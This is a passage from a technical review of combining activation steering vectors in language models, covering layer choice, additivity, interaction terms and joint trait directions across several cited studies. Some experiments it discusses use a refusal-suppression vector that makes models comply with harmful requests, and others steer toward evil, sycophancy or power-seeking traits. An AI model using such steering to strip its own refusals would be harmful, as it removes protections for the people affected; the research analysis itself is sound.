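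Adding a third attribute moved steering from below prompting to above it, largely because models follow some prompts better than others. They readily obey a request for a short answer in German, which makes prompting hard to beat on that task. But they often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them not to, which lowers the prompting score whenever refusal suppression is one of the goals. A higher score than prompting is therefore weak evidence of how much the vectors interfere with each other. Measuring interference requires comparing the combined score with each vector's effect alone. The team made this comparison for each language in an appendix and found that, in Qwen2.5-32B, adding refusal suppression to language steering reduced the overall score only for German and Russian.

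Kang and colleagues suggest that the combinations work because the vectors are nearly orthogonal. In the late layers of that model, the German and Russian vectors overlapped more with the refusal vector than the other language vectors did, and the language and conciseness vectors also had slightly positive cosines. But these cosines compare vectors from the same layer, while the experiment added the language vector at an earlier layer than the others. The relevant measure would be how much the language vector, once transformed by the layers in between, overlaps with the second vector at the layer where the second vector is added. Overlap in the late layers, where the team added nothing, is at best an indirect sign of this.

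The study also never injected both vectors of a pair at the same layer, so the results don't show that the pairs succeeded because their vectors were at separate layers. The three-way combination did add the refusal and conciseness vectors at one layer in all four models, and it still beat the prompt. The experiments did not include refusal suppression plus conciseness without language, the one pair that would have tested same-layer addition directly.

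Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, also injected each vector at the layer that worked best for it. They used instructions that a script can check, such as writing in lowercase, using JSON or avoiding a certain word. They combined format instructions with a length limit, and lowercase with a forbidden word, on Microsoft's Phi-3. Compliance with both instructions rose in each test. The team did not try merged vectors because van der Weij and colleagues had already found them largely unsuccessful, so this result is not independent evidence against merging.

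A detail of the method may have helped. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues did not fix the coefficient in advance but calculated it from the current activation:

c = z − h · u

Here u is the format vector scaled to length 1, and z is the average projection onto u for prompts that contain the instruction. The formula moves the activation to the same point along u regardless of where it starts. The length vector was added at layer 12, and most of the format vectors were added at later layers. If the length vector had pushed the activation 3 units backward along u by then, c would have risen by 3 to compensate. The formula therefore corrects for the transformed overlap along u without measuring it. It doesn't correct for the format vector's effect on the length vector, which had a fixed coefficient.

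### Comparing the two procedures directly

Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, compared merged vectors with separate ones on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One set of tests combined four risky traits, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and another combined evil, hallucination and sycophancy. They measured how much a trait's score, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose per unit of steering strength, both for difference-in-means vectors and for trained vectors of the kind that Cao and colleagues introduced. The table averages these published slopes over the four risky traits.

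| Model and type of vector | Merged at one layer | One layer per vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, difference in means | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Llama, trained | 0.022 | 0.142 |
| Mistral, difference in means | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| Mistral, trained | 0.017 | 0.004 |

Injecting vectors at separate layers worked better than injecting them at one layer on Llama, but worse on Mistral. Across both sets of traits, separate layers gave the steeper slope in 11 of 14 cases on Llama and 6 of 14 on Mistral.

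Strength could account for much of the gap on Llama. The merged vector is an average, so each of the four traits gets a quarter of the strength it gets at its own layer. If the effects grew in proportion to strength, summing the vectors instead of averaging them would multiply the merged slopes by four, to 0.062 and 0.088. Separate layers would still produce larger slopes, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of more than 6. The proportionality is an assumption, and summing might also damage the text.

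The choice of layers probably matters on Mistral. Wicaksana and colleagues chose layers by testing how well a vector at each one separated responses with the trait from responses without it. Three of the four risky traits did best at layer 0, the first layer. Because no two vectors could share a layer, the procedure moved two of them to layers 1 and 2. A rule against sharing can therefore move vectors to layers where they separate the responses less well. The merged vectors were injected at layer 13 or layer 8.

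The paper's own method, SYNC, chooses a layer for each trait at every token, and it had the steepest slope in 21 of 28 cases. SYNC also adds the averaged vector at every layer while the model reads the prompt, and this step accounted for most of its advantage over fixed separate layers. When the team kept this step but fixed the layers used during generation, most of the improvement on the risky traits remained. A merged vector can evidently steer several traits at once if the model receives enough of it.

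Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, came closer to a comparison at equal strength. They built vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhyme, sarcasm and short punchy sentences, and for each one chose a coefficient and either layer 16 or layer 20. They then combined the styles in pairs, and a judge scored both styles and the text's coherence from 0 to 100. Used alone, the styles had averaged about 76 on Qwen2.5-7B and 72 on Llama-3.1-8B.

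| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| One layer, overlap removed from the second vector | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| One layer, mean of the two | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Layer 16, equal lengths | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Layer 20, equal lengths | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

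The first two rows are the most comparable because both use the full tuned coefficients. Style scores were 3 points higher with separate layers on Qwen and 3.5 points lower on Llama. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so neither difference is strong evidence that either method is better. Coherence was poor with both methods.

The two methods are not perfectly matched. Removing the overlap between the vectors shortens the second one slightly, and no test added the unmodified vectors at one layer. When two styles had the same best layer, the separate-layer method moved one of them by a single layer, which is about the smallest separation possible. The single-style averages used for each row also differ slightly, so the methods seem to have been tested on different sets of style pairs.

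Subbiah and colleagues suggest that separate layers amplify both styles at once and so damage the text, while a shared layer may let the model balance them. Differences in steering strength offer a simpler explanation. The equal-length methods scale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply the result by about twice the typical vector length at that layer. For a pair, this adds each vector at roughly its natural length, equivalent to a coefficient of 1. For the other methods, the team searched coefficients from 1 to 5 before adjusting them more finely, so those methods probably steered more strongly. The equal-length methods also produced more coherent text as the team combined more styles, because each vector's share of the fixed total shrank.

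### What separation itself contributes

None of these experiments meets all the conditions of a clean test. Such a test would use two vectors that each work about equally well at two layers. It would compare injecting one vector at each layer with injecting both at the first layer and both at the second, using the same coefficients and the same range of strengths. It would also measure each vector alone at each layer, to separate the harm caused by a bad layer from the harm caused by interference.

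The best-supported benefit of injecting vectors at separate layers is that each vector can go at a layer where it works. For example, a language vector that has almost no effect in late layers can't usefully share a late layer with another vector, even if the two barely overlap. When both vectors work well at the same layer, this benefit disappears, and separating them may move one to a layer where it works less well.

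Separation may also reduce cancellation, but the evidence is indirect. The strongest is Sinii and colleagues' finding that a vector's effect becomes nearly orthogonal to later steering vectors. Separation should help most when the layers are far apart, because a single layer can transform the first vector only a little, and a concept's own vectors are similar at adjacent layers. Van der Weij and colleagues used only neighboring layers, which makes it more likely that their finer sweep of strengths produced part of the improvement. When two vectors have the same best layer, adjusting both coefficients while the vectors are active together is probably a better first step than moving one of them to an adjacent layer.

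## Whether the effects of two vectors add up

If the effects of steering vectors add, a researcher with ten vectors can test each one alone and predict how all 45 pairs will behave. Otherwise, the researcher has to test every combination. The cosine between two vectors isn't enough to determine whether their effects add.

### The interaction term

Let f(h) be the measured strength of one attribute, such as a judge's score for nervousness, when the activation at the steered layer is h. Let a and b be two steering vectors, already multiplied by their coefficients. The effect of a alone is f(h + a) − f(h). Additivity means that the pair changes the score by the sum of the two separate effects, and the interaction term measures any departure from this:

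I = f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h)

I is positive when the pair raises the score by more than the sum of the vectors' separate effects, and negative when it raises the score by less. Each of the four terms is an average over many responses. If the averages are independent and equally precise, the standard error of I is twice that of each average, so small interactions are hard to tell from noise.

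For small movements, a second-order expansion shows what I depends on:

f(h + a) ≈ f(h) + gᵀa + ½aᵀHa

Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of f along each coordinate, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the activation moves. Expanding f(h + b) and f(h + a + b) in the same way makes every term cancel except one:

I ≈ aᵀHb

The interaction is thus the amount by which moving along b changes the slope of f along a. Cosine similarity depends on aᵀb, which doesn't involve H, so it doesn't measure how the model responds. Suppose f(x, y) = xy and the activation starts at the origin. Adding either a = (1, 0) or b = (0, 1) alone leaves f at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. The whole effect is interaction, even though the vectors are orthogonal. If f is linear, H is zero and the effects add whatever the cosine similarity.

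According to the formula, doubling both coefficients roughly doubles each vector's own effect but quadruples the interaction, so weak steering is closer to additive than strong steering. At high strengths, the expansion may be inaccurate.

### Where interactions come from

Normalization is one reason the effects of two vectors may not add up. Before each layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream according to its overall size. Suppose the activation h has length 10, the steering vectors a and b each have length 5, and all three are orthogonal. After rescaling to length 1, the component along a is 5/√125 = 0.447 if only a is added and 5/√150 = 0.408 if b is also present. Adding b therefore shrinks the component along a by 9%, even though the two vectors don't overlap. If a and b each have length 1.5, or 15% of the activation's length, the loss is only about 1%. Normalization alone should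 therefore cause little interference between two vectors of moderate strength.

Attention can also create interactions. An attention head gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens up to that point. If a changes the weights and b changes the vectors being averaged, the output contains the product of the two changes. This product is zero if b shifts every token's vector equally, because the weights always sum to 1. A steering vector added to every token causes a roughly equal shift at the next layer, but Sinii and colleagues found that its effect varies more between tokens at later layers, so the product can be nonzero there.

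The scoring scale can produce an interaction between two vectors even when their effects inside the model add up. Suppose the score is 100/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped function of some internal quantity z, and each vector adds exactly 2 to z. The table shows the scores for two starting points.

| Starting point | Unsteered | Either vector alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling (z = 1) | 73.1 | 95.3 | 99.3 | about −18 |
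| Near the floor (z = −5) | 0.7 | 4.7 | 26.9 | about +18 |

Near the top of the scale, adding the separate effects gives an impossible predicted score of 117, so the vectors seem to interfere. Near the bottom, the same vectors seem to amplify each other. Converting the score back to z, which is the log-odds when the score is a probability, removes the interaction in both cases.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, some typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic persona, and steered it toward that persona. As the steering coefficient rose, the probability of an answer matching the persona followed an S-shaped curve, while the log-odds changed roughly linearly. They also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. The examples and the steering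 vector had additive effects on the log-odds, and a formula based on this predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

This is only indirect evidence about pairs of vectors, since Bigelow and colleagues combined one vector with examples. The linear relationship also held only up to a coefficient of 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. Still, the result is a good reason to check for floor and ceiling effects before attributing apparent interference to the vectors.

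### A pair that added almost exactly

The clearest direct evidence for additivity comes from *PERSONA*, by Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They made difference-in-means vectors for both ends of each Big Five personality dimension, which gave ten vectors such as "inventive", "careless" and "nervous". They multiply a vector by a coefficient to set the trait's intensity, add vectors to combine traits, and subtract a vector to suppress its trait. To test addition, they steered Qwen2.5-7B with "inventive" and "nervous", each with a coefficient of 1, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses from 0 to 100. The last two rows below are calculated from their scores.

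| Steering | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| "Inventive" alone | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| "Nervous" alone | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Prediction if effects add | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Interaction | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Each trait kept about 98% of the gain that its own vector had produced alone. The side effect on carelessness also matched the prediction exactly, at 11.2 points, but this is weak evidence that the effects add up. "Inventive" alone raised carelessness by only 0.7 points, so almost any result close to the 10.5 for "nervous" alone would have seemed additive. The pair was also an easy test, because the two vectors barely overlap and neither has much effect on the other's trait.

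The paper's single-vector results provide a harder test of whether effects add, because doubling a coefficient is the same as adding the vector to itself. If effects add, the second addition should raise the score as much as the first.

| Vector | Unsteered | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | +0.3 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | +18.6 |
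| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | −26.9 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | −68.6 |

Only "solitary" passes. The ceiling explains the result for "outgoing", because the two steps are nearly equal, at 1.9 and 2.0, when the scores are treated as percentages and converted to log-odds. It doesn't explain the results for "nervous", where the steps are 1.7 and 3.6, or "careless", where they are 5.2 and 1.6. The conversion is rough because a judge's score isn't a probability, but these differences are large.

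Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the response to scaling as strongly linear, because questionnaire scores for most traits had correlations above 0.9 with the coefficient. That standard is too weak to establish linearity. Scores for the trait "careless" were 0.7, 2.8, 83.8 and 96.2 at coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their correlation with the coefficient is 0.93, even though most of the rise happens between 0 and 1.

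In another experiment, the team kept the "outgoing" vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Extraversion moved by at most 1.2 points, which they took as evidence that the two traits are independent. But comparing the agreeableness scores with the results for "compassionate" alone shows an interaction that the paper doesn't discuss. Subtracting "compassionate" lowered the score from 90.8 to 71.8 on its own, but only from 91.0 to 85.3 when "outgoing" was also present. The interaction is +13.3 points, well beyond the reported margins of one or two points. This assumes that both experiments used the same scale, which seems likely because their scores nearly match when "compassionate" is added. In those cases the interactions are only +0.1 and +1.1, but the unsteered score was already above 90, so the vector had little room to raise it.

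"Nervous" and "careless", whose vectors have a cosine of 0.60, might have been the most informative pair to combine. Feng and colleagues tested whether this overlap causes problems, but they steered with "nervous" alone. At a coefficient of 2, it raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. This cross-effect doesn't show what happens when both vectors are applied together.

The evidence for additivity is therefore narrow. The paper reports all four measurements from the same experiment for only one of the 45 possible pairs of its ten vectors. It also tests a few other sums and differences with a questionnaire, but mainly to check whether scores moved in the right direction. For example, "outgoing" minus "solitary" raised extraversion more than "outgoing" alone.

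### A survey of 171 pairs

A much larger study found that most pairs interfere. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, took 19 traits, including optimism, humor, anger and sycophancy, and tested every pair in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5 each, the highest value in their single-vector tests. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scored each trait from 0 to 100. The team compared each score with the highest score that the trait's own vector had reached alone, and sorted the pairs into three categories:

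- **Constructive:** both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points.
- **Dominant:** one trait scores at least 50, while the other falls by more than 20 points.
- **Destructive:** both traits fall by more than 20 points.

The outcome depended heavily on whether the model already showed the traits. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and its vector adds no more than 10 points. Three of the 19 traits were natural.

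| Type of pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean of the two scores added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| One natural | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| Neither natural | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 86 |

All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that the model doesn't show by default. These pairs included angry with evil, evil with sarcastic, and evil with sycophantic.

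These categories measure interference, which can occur even when the effects of two vectors add exactly. Suppose a model scores 30 for somberness without steering, 85 with a "somber" vector, 5 with a "humorous" vector and 60 with both. Adding the humorous vector to the somber one lowers the score by 25 points, enough to count as interference, but the humorous vector also lowers it by 25 points on its own, so the effects add exactly: 85 − 25 = 60. Effects can also fail to add when there is no apparent interference. If two vectors each raise a score from 10 to 80, and the pair raises it to 90, neither seems to harm the other, but their combined effect is 60 points less than the sum of their separate effects, an interaction of −60. Calculating interactions for the 171 pairs would also require each vector's effect on the other trait, which the categories leave out.

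Geometric cancellation doesn't explain the destructive pairs, because their vectors pointed in more similar directions, on average, than those in the other pairs. The mean cosine was +0.24 for destructive pairs, +0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant pairs.

A more likely cause is that the two vectors together move the activation too far. If they are equally long and have a cosine of 0.24, adding both at a strength of 2.5 moves the activation as far as adding one at 3.9. Zeng and colleagues never tested a single vector above 2.5, so scores for some traits might collapse at that distance even without a second vector. They acknowledge that they didn't include random vectors of matching length, which would show how much damage extra movement does in any direction. The published pair results also don't include coherence scores, so a low score for both traits could mean that the text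 became incoherent.

Experiments on pairs of writing styles provide some support for this. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each style's coefficient to keep coherence at 75 or above when the vector was used alone. When they combined two vectors at these coefficients, style scores fell by 16 to 29 points on average, and coherence dropped well below 75.

Total movement can't be the whole explanation, though. With the reported cosines and equally long vectors, the sums for constructive pairs would be only about 5% shorter than those for destructive pairs. Also, if strong steering usually ruined the text, natural traits should have disappeared too, yet none of the 48 pairs with one natural trait was destructive. This evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because the natural trait in each pair is one of the same three. A natural trait also appears without its own vector, so it only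 has to persist when the other vector is added.

The definitions add to the uncertainty because they overlap and leave gaps. If both traits fall from 95 to 70, the pair counts as both dominant and destructive. If one trait reaches only 45 alone and stays there, the pair may fit no category. The average for constructive pairs is also odd. Their combined scores should be at least 100, and the reported mean is 106. Without the three pairs of natural traits, the mean drops to about 103, so almost all of the other 61 pairs would have to be barely above the threshold. It seems more likely that the team counted some pairs as constructive because a weak trait stayed weak. The destructive group is more convincing, since its mean combined score of 56 averages only about 28 per trait.

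Under the second-order formula, larger coefficients alone can't explain the gap between the two studies. Raising both coefficients from 1 to 2.5 multiplies the interaction by 6.25, which would turn the −0.6 for nervousness in Feng and colleagues' test into about −4. Zeng and colleagues found many losses of more than 20. The comparison is loose because the two studies use different models, traits and vector lengths. But either some of Zeng and colleagues' pairs interact much more strongly, or their steering goes beyond the range where the formula applies.

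### Two directors with opposite moral tones

Two traits can have opposite meanings without their vectors pointing in opposite directions. In *Creative Collision*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Sahoo and Shenk built vectors for the film directors Steven Spielberg, representing optimism and redemption, and Martin Scorsese, representing moral darkness. Each vector was the mean activation on 100 passages associated with the director's films minus the mean on 100 neutral passages. The vectors had a cosine similarity of +0.29, probably because both sets of film passages were more cinematic than the neutral text.

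The pair of vectors was never added at full strength. Sahoo and Shenk used a weighted average,

(1 − m) × Spielberg + m × Scorsese

and multiplied it by an overall strength before adding it at layers 20 to 38 of a 14-billion-parameter model. The model then wrote short scenes about a moral choice, and a classifier rated their moral tone from −1 (dark) to +1 (optimistic). The natural expectation is that the tone darkens steadily as m rises. At a strength of 1, however, the lowest reported score was −0.38 at 25% Scorsese, while pure Scorsese scored about 0. At a strength of 1.5, every mixture scored about 0, including the two pure ones, so mixing can't have caused that collapse.

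Sahoo and Shenk attribute the low score at 25% to interference between the two vectors, but their design can't establish this. Testing for an interaction at that point requires scores for Spielberg alone at 0.75, Scorsese alone at 0.25 and the unsteered model, none of which are in the paper. If each vector's effect is nonlinear, the score can dip as the proportions of the mixture change, even when the two effects add perfectly. The dip itself is also doubtful, because the published spread for pure Spielberg runs from −1.0 to +0.25, and its midpoint is almost the same as the supposed low point.

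A second classifier, which judged whether a scene resembled Spielberg or Scorsese, labeled nearly every mixture Spielberg. The average probability of Spielberg was 0.97 at 75% Scorsese and still 0.49 at 100% Scorsese. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that the model's training favors positive stories, which would fit the finding that natural traits withstand other vectors. But without a score for unsteered scenes, we can't rule out that the classifier tends to label this model's writing as Spielberg.

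Mixing did appear to limit the damage to the text at high strength. At a strength of 2, perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the unsteered model, was about 8 or 9 for the mixtures with 25% or 50% Scorsese, compared with 28 for pure Spielberg and 20 for pure Scorsese. The paper attributes this to averaging, which shortens the vector. With a cosine of 0.29 between the two vectors, an equal mixture is 0.80 times as long as either one. A full sum would be 1.61 times as long, so the benefit wouldn't carry over to ordinary addition. Low perplexity also didn't guarantee good writing, since some of the same mixtures produced extremely long run-on sentences.

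### When additivity is a fair approximation

Additivity is a reasonable starting assumption when the steering is weak enough to leave the text coherent, the scores are far from the ends of their scales, and each vector has little effect on the other's attribute. "Inventive" and "nervous" at a coefficient of 1 largely meet these conditions. No published work supports the assumption for two strongly steered traits that the model rarely shows, such as anger and sarcasm at 2.5.

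Testing each vector at half and full strength can show early that two effects may not add up. If the second half of the strength changes the score much more or much less than the first half, the score is curved in that direction, and the curvature may also change the effect of a second vector. But passing this test doesn't guarantee that the effects add up. In the example where f(x, y) = xy, the response to each vector alone is a straight line, and the interaction appears only when both are present.

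The more reliable check is to take all four measurements for the intended pair, on both attributes and on coherence, then repeat them with both coefficients halved. If the second-order formula holds, the interaction should fall to about a quarter while each vector's own effect falls by half. If replacing one vector with a random direction of the same length makes the remaining trait drop just as much as it did in the original pair, the cause is probably the extra movement, and lowering the coefficients will help more than changing the angle between the vectors.

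## Whether a direction for two traits is the sum of the single-trait directions

The effects of two steering vectors can add even when a better direction for the pair exists. Feng and colleagues found that the effects of "inventive" and "nervous" nearly added, but they didn't have a joint direction for comparison, which is a vector extracted from text that shows both traits together. Suppose the single-trait vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the joint direction is (0.7, 0.6, 0.39). Adding the first two may raise both traits, but every weighted sum of them has a third coordinate of 0, so it would lack that part of the joint direction even if the model uses it to blend the traits.

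For difference-in-means vectors, four averages decide the matter. Let μ₁₁ be the mean activation on text with both traits, μ₁₀ and μ₀₁ the means on text with only the first or only the second, and μ₀₀ the mean on text with neither. The joint direction is μ₁₁ − μ₀₀. If each single-trait vector comes from text that lacks the other trait, the joint direction minus their sum is

μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀

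This has the same form as the interaction term for outputs, but it is a vector inside the model. It can be zero even when the effects on the output don't add, and nonzero when they do.

The choice of text can also guarantee that the single-trait vectors add up to the two-trait direction. Suppose half the examples in every single-trait group show the other trait as well. The first vector is then ½(μ₁₁ + μ₁₀) − ½(μ₀₁ + μ₀₀), and the second is ½(μ₁₁ + μ₀₁) − ½(μ₁₀ + μ₀₀). Their sum is exactly the two-trait direction, μ₁₁ − μ₀₀, whatever the four averages are, so any model would pass the test.

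### A test with Jungian functions

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, extracted joint directions for personality and measured how much of each one the single-trait vectors could reproduce. Their traits come from a scheme based on Carl Jung's psychological types: thinking (T), feeling (F), sensing (S) and intuition (N), each in an introverted (i) or extraverted (e) form. Ti, for instance, emphasizes logical consistency, and Ne explores possibilities. Psychologists dispute the scheme, and the team uses it only as a set of labels. The procedure had five steps:

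1. Llama-3.1-70B wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, such as Jay Gatsby and Aladdin, guided by tags from human ratings.
2. A model played each character and filled in a questionnaire, which gave the character a score from 0 to 100 on each of the eight functions.
3. For a single function, the team ranked the characters by that score and took the top ten and the bottom ten. For a joint target, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores.
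4. The model answered five open-ended questions as each selected character. The team averaged the activations over the answers and took the difference in means between the high and low groups.
5. They fitted the joint direction u₁₂, scaled to length 1, as a weighted sum of the two single-function vectors by least squares:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The residual r is the part of the joint direction that lies outside the plane of the two vectors. Its length is 0 if the joint direction lies in the plane and 1 if it is orthogonal to it. A random direction in thousands of dimensions has a residual of almost 1, so a smaller residual than that is only weak evidence that the joint direction is a combination of the two vectors. A stricter test is to fit the same two vectors to the joint direction of two other functions and compare the residuals.

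The team tested twelve joint targets, each pairing an introverted function with an extraverted function of a different type.

| Model | Mean residual | Lowest | Highest | Mean for unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The square of a residual is the share of the joint direction's squared length that lies outside the plane, which is 14% for a residual of 0.38 and 59% for 0.77. The matching vectors therefore account for far more of a joint direction than unrelated ones do, but unrelated ones still account for about 40% on Llama and Qwen. All these directions evidently share a component, much as Pan and colleagues' value vectors shared a shift toward opinionated text. Ni + Te had the lowest residual on every model and Si + Ne the highest. On Gemma, the residual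 for Si + Ne was higher than the average for unrelated vectors.

A small residual doesn't mean plain addition would work, because the fitted weights can take any value. On Gemma, the weights for Fi + Te were 0.02 and 1.02, so the "joint" direction was almost the Te vector alone. One weight was 0.15 or smaller in half of Gemma's targets, and Zai and colleagues caution against reading that model's low residuals as stronger composition. For Ti + Fe, the weights were 1.89 and 1.00. If all three vectors have length 1, those weights imply a cosine of about −0.95 between Ti and Fe. The equal-weight sum of Ti and Fe would then have a length of 0.3 and a cosine of roughly 0.4 with the joint direction, even though the residual is 0.19.

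The team steered with only one joint direction, Ti + Ne on Llama, which moved both questionnaire scores together. The steered model filled in the questionnaire itself, so the result concerns how the model describes itself. The unsteered scores of 87.9 and 85.6 left little room for increases, and most of the movement in the single-function tests was downward.

Zai and colleagues acknowledge that they never steered with the fitted combination. Without that run, or one with the equal-weight sum, there is no evidence that the joint direction does anything the single vectors can't. The comparison would have been informative for this pair, whose fitted weights were 0.93 and 0.25. Those weights imply that the equal-weight sum would have a cosine of about 0.77 with the joint direction, compared with 0.93 for the best combination of the single vectors.

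### Two biases in the residual

Ranking characters by the sum of their two trait scores biases the result toward finding that the joint direction is the sum of the single-trait directions. A character with scores of 95 and 55 ranks the same as one with 75 on both, so the high group can include characters who mainly show one trait and whose activations resemble single-trait examples. If one score varies more than the other, it will have more influence on the ranking, which may be why some of Gemma's joint directions nearly match a single vector. Ranking by the lower of the two scores would pick characters who show both traits.

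The groups can also share members. A character in the top ten for Ti + Ne may also be in the top ten for Ti, and then the same activations enter both vectors. This overlap pulls the joint direction toward the plane of its own pair more than toward the plane of an unrelated pair, so the comparison with unrelated pairs doesn't remove the bias.

Small groups push the residual the other way. Each vector rests on only twenty characters, and their activations also reflect everything else about them. Suppose the true directions add exactly, the two single-trait vectors are orthogonal, and independent noise makes up a share p of each vector's squared length. In a high-dimensional space the noise is nearly orthogonal to everything else, so the residual is

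√(1 − (1 − p)²)

With 10% noise, the residual is 0.44, which is higher than the Llama average of 0.38. About 7.5% noise would produce 0.38, so noise alone could account for the whole average, although shared characters would make the noise less independent and the residual smaller.

One could measure the noise by extracting the same joint direction from two separate sets of characters, and the dataset is large enough for this. Under the same assumptions, the cosine between the two versions would be 1 − p, so a value near 0.92 would mean that noise could explain Llama's average residual. Bigger groups would also reduce the noise, but they would include less extreme characters.

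A residual can still carry information. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the same split in CLIP, a model that scores how well captions match images. They divided the vector for a query such as "A and B" into a part in the plane of the vectors for "A" and "B" and a residual, then ranked images by the residual alone. For "and", "or" and "not", this ranking put a correct image above an incorrect one 68% to 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. Shuffling the residuals between concepts reduced this to chance, which rules out noise as the explanation. Amplifying the residual in "not A" queries raised their accuracy from 12% to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", however, ranking by the residual tended to put incorrect images above correct ones.

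The method used on CLIP's captions would also apply to steering vectors. A researcher could steer once with the part of a joint direction that lies in the plane of the two single-trait directions and once with the residual, both scaled to the same length, and compare their effects on the output.

### Many vectors for one behavior

That test matters because vectors pointing in very different directions can produce the same behavior. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector that made a small Qwen model answer in code when added at layer 8. G-W then used an optimizer to search for other vectors that led to the same activations at layer 16, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The residual stream had 2,048 dimensions, and more than 800 of these vectors still made the model write code, mostly in Python.

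A natural explanation is that each of these vectors contains a little of a single "code" direction. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of orthogonal vectors can't sum to more than 1, so 800 equally good vectors could each have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, with that direction. Such a small overlap fits with the new vectors' length of around 20, compared with 7 for the original. Those that Jacob G-W shortened to 7 stopped working.

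The explanation fails when the vectors are averaged. Averaging preserves the component along the shared direction and shrinks everything else, so under this explanation the average should work at least as well as a typical single vector. But with the average of the first 20, the model refused the test request, as it does without steering. Averages worked again once they were rescaled to the length of the original vectors. The effect of steering is therefore not simply proportional to the component along one direction.

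The finding means that a vector outside the plane of two others may have the same effect as their sum. It doesn't imply that the Jungian residuals have no effect, because the finding's vectors came from an optimizer, while averaging activations gives one particular vector.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering results can't single out one vector as the model's own direction for a trait. For small movements, adding αv to the activations changes the model's logits, the token scores that it converts into probabilities, by about αJv, where J is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v. A joint direction's residual could consist entirely of such directions.

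Their experiments support a weaker claim. They built vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and added random orthogonal directions to them. Classifiers scored the text almost the same with and without the added directions, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But on Qwen, the formality vector shifted the logits by 43.7 units, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same length shifted them by a further 40.9, so the orthogonal direction was not inert.

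Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changes the logits more than adding an orthogonal one does. On Qwen, adding the orthogonal vector changed them 0.67 to 0.73 times as much. One would expect a ratio of about 0.71 (1/√2) even if no direction were inert, because swapping a vector for an orthogonal one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the orthogonal one. The ratios on Llama were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, but there the steering vectors themselves moved the logits more than the orthogonal ones did.

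They also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the classifier's scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors can also get similar scores because neither has much effect, so it matters how both compare with unsteered text. It is safe to conclude that many vectors can pass the same coarse test of behavior, even when they change the model's predictions in different ways.

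### Composing tasks learned from examples

For tasks, unlike traits, researchers have steered with both the extracted joint vector and the composed one. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A function vector is the summed output of a few attention heads that matter for the task. Adding it to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task anyway. To get the capital of the last country in a list, the team computed

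Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

where "Last-Copy" repeats the last item and "First-Capital" gives the capital of the first. For "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the right answer is Paris. The formula sets the interaction between the four averages to zero. The table shows accuracy on GPT-J, an early open model, for five of the eight tasks.

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from the combined task | Composed vector |
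|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
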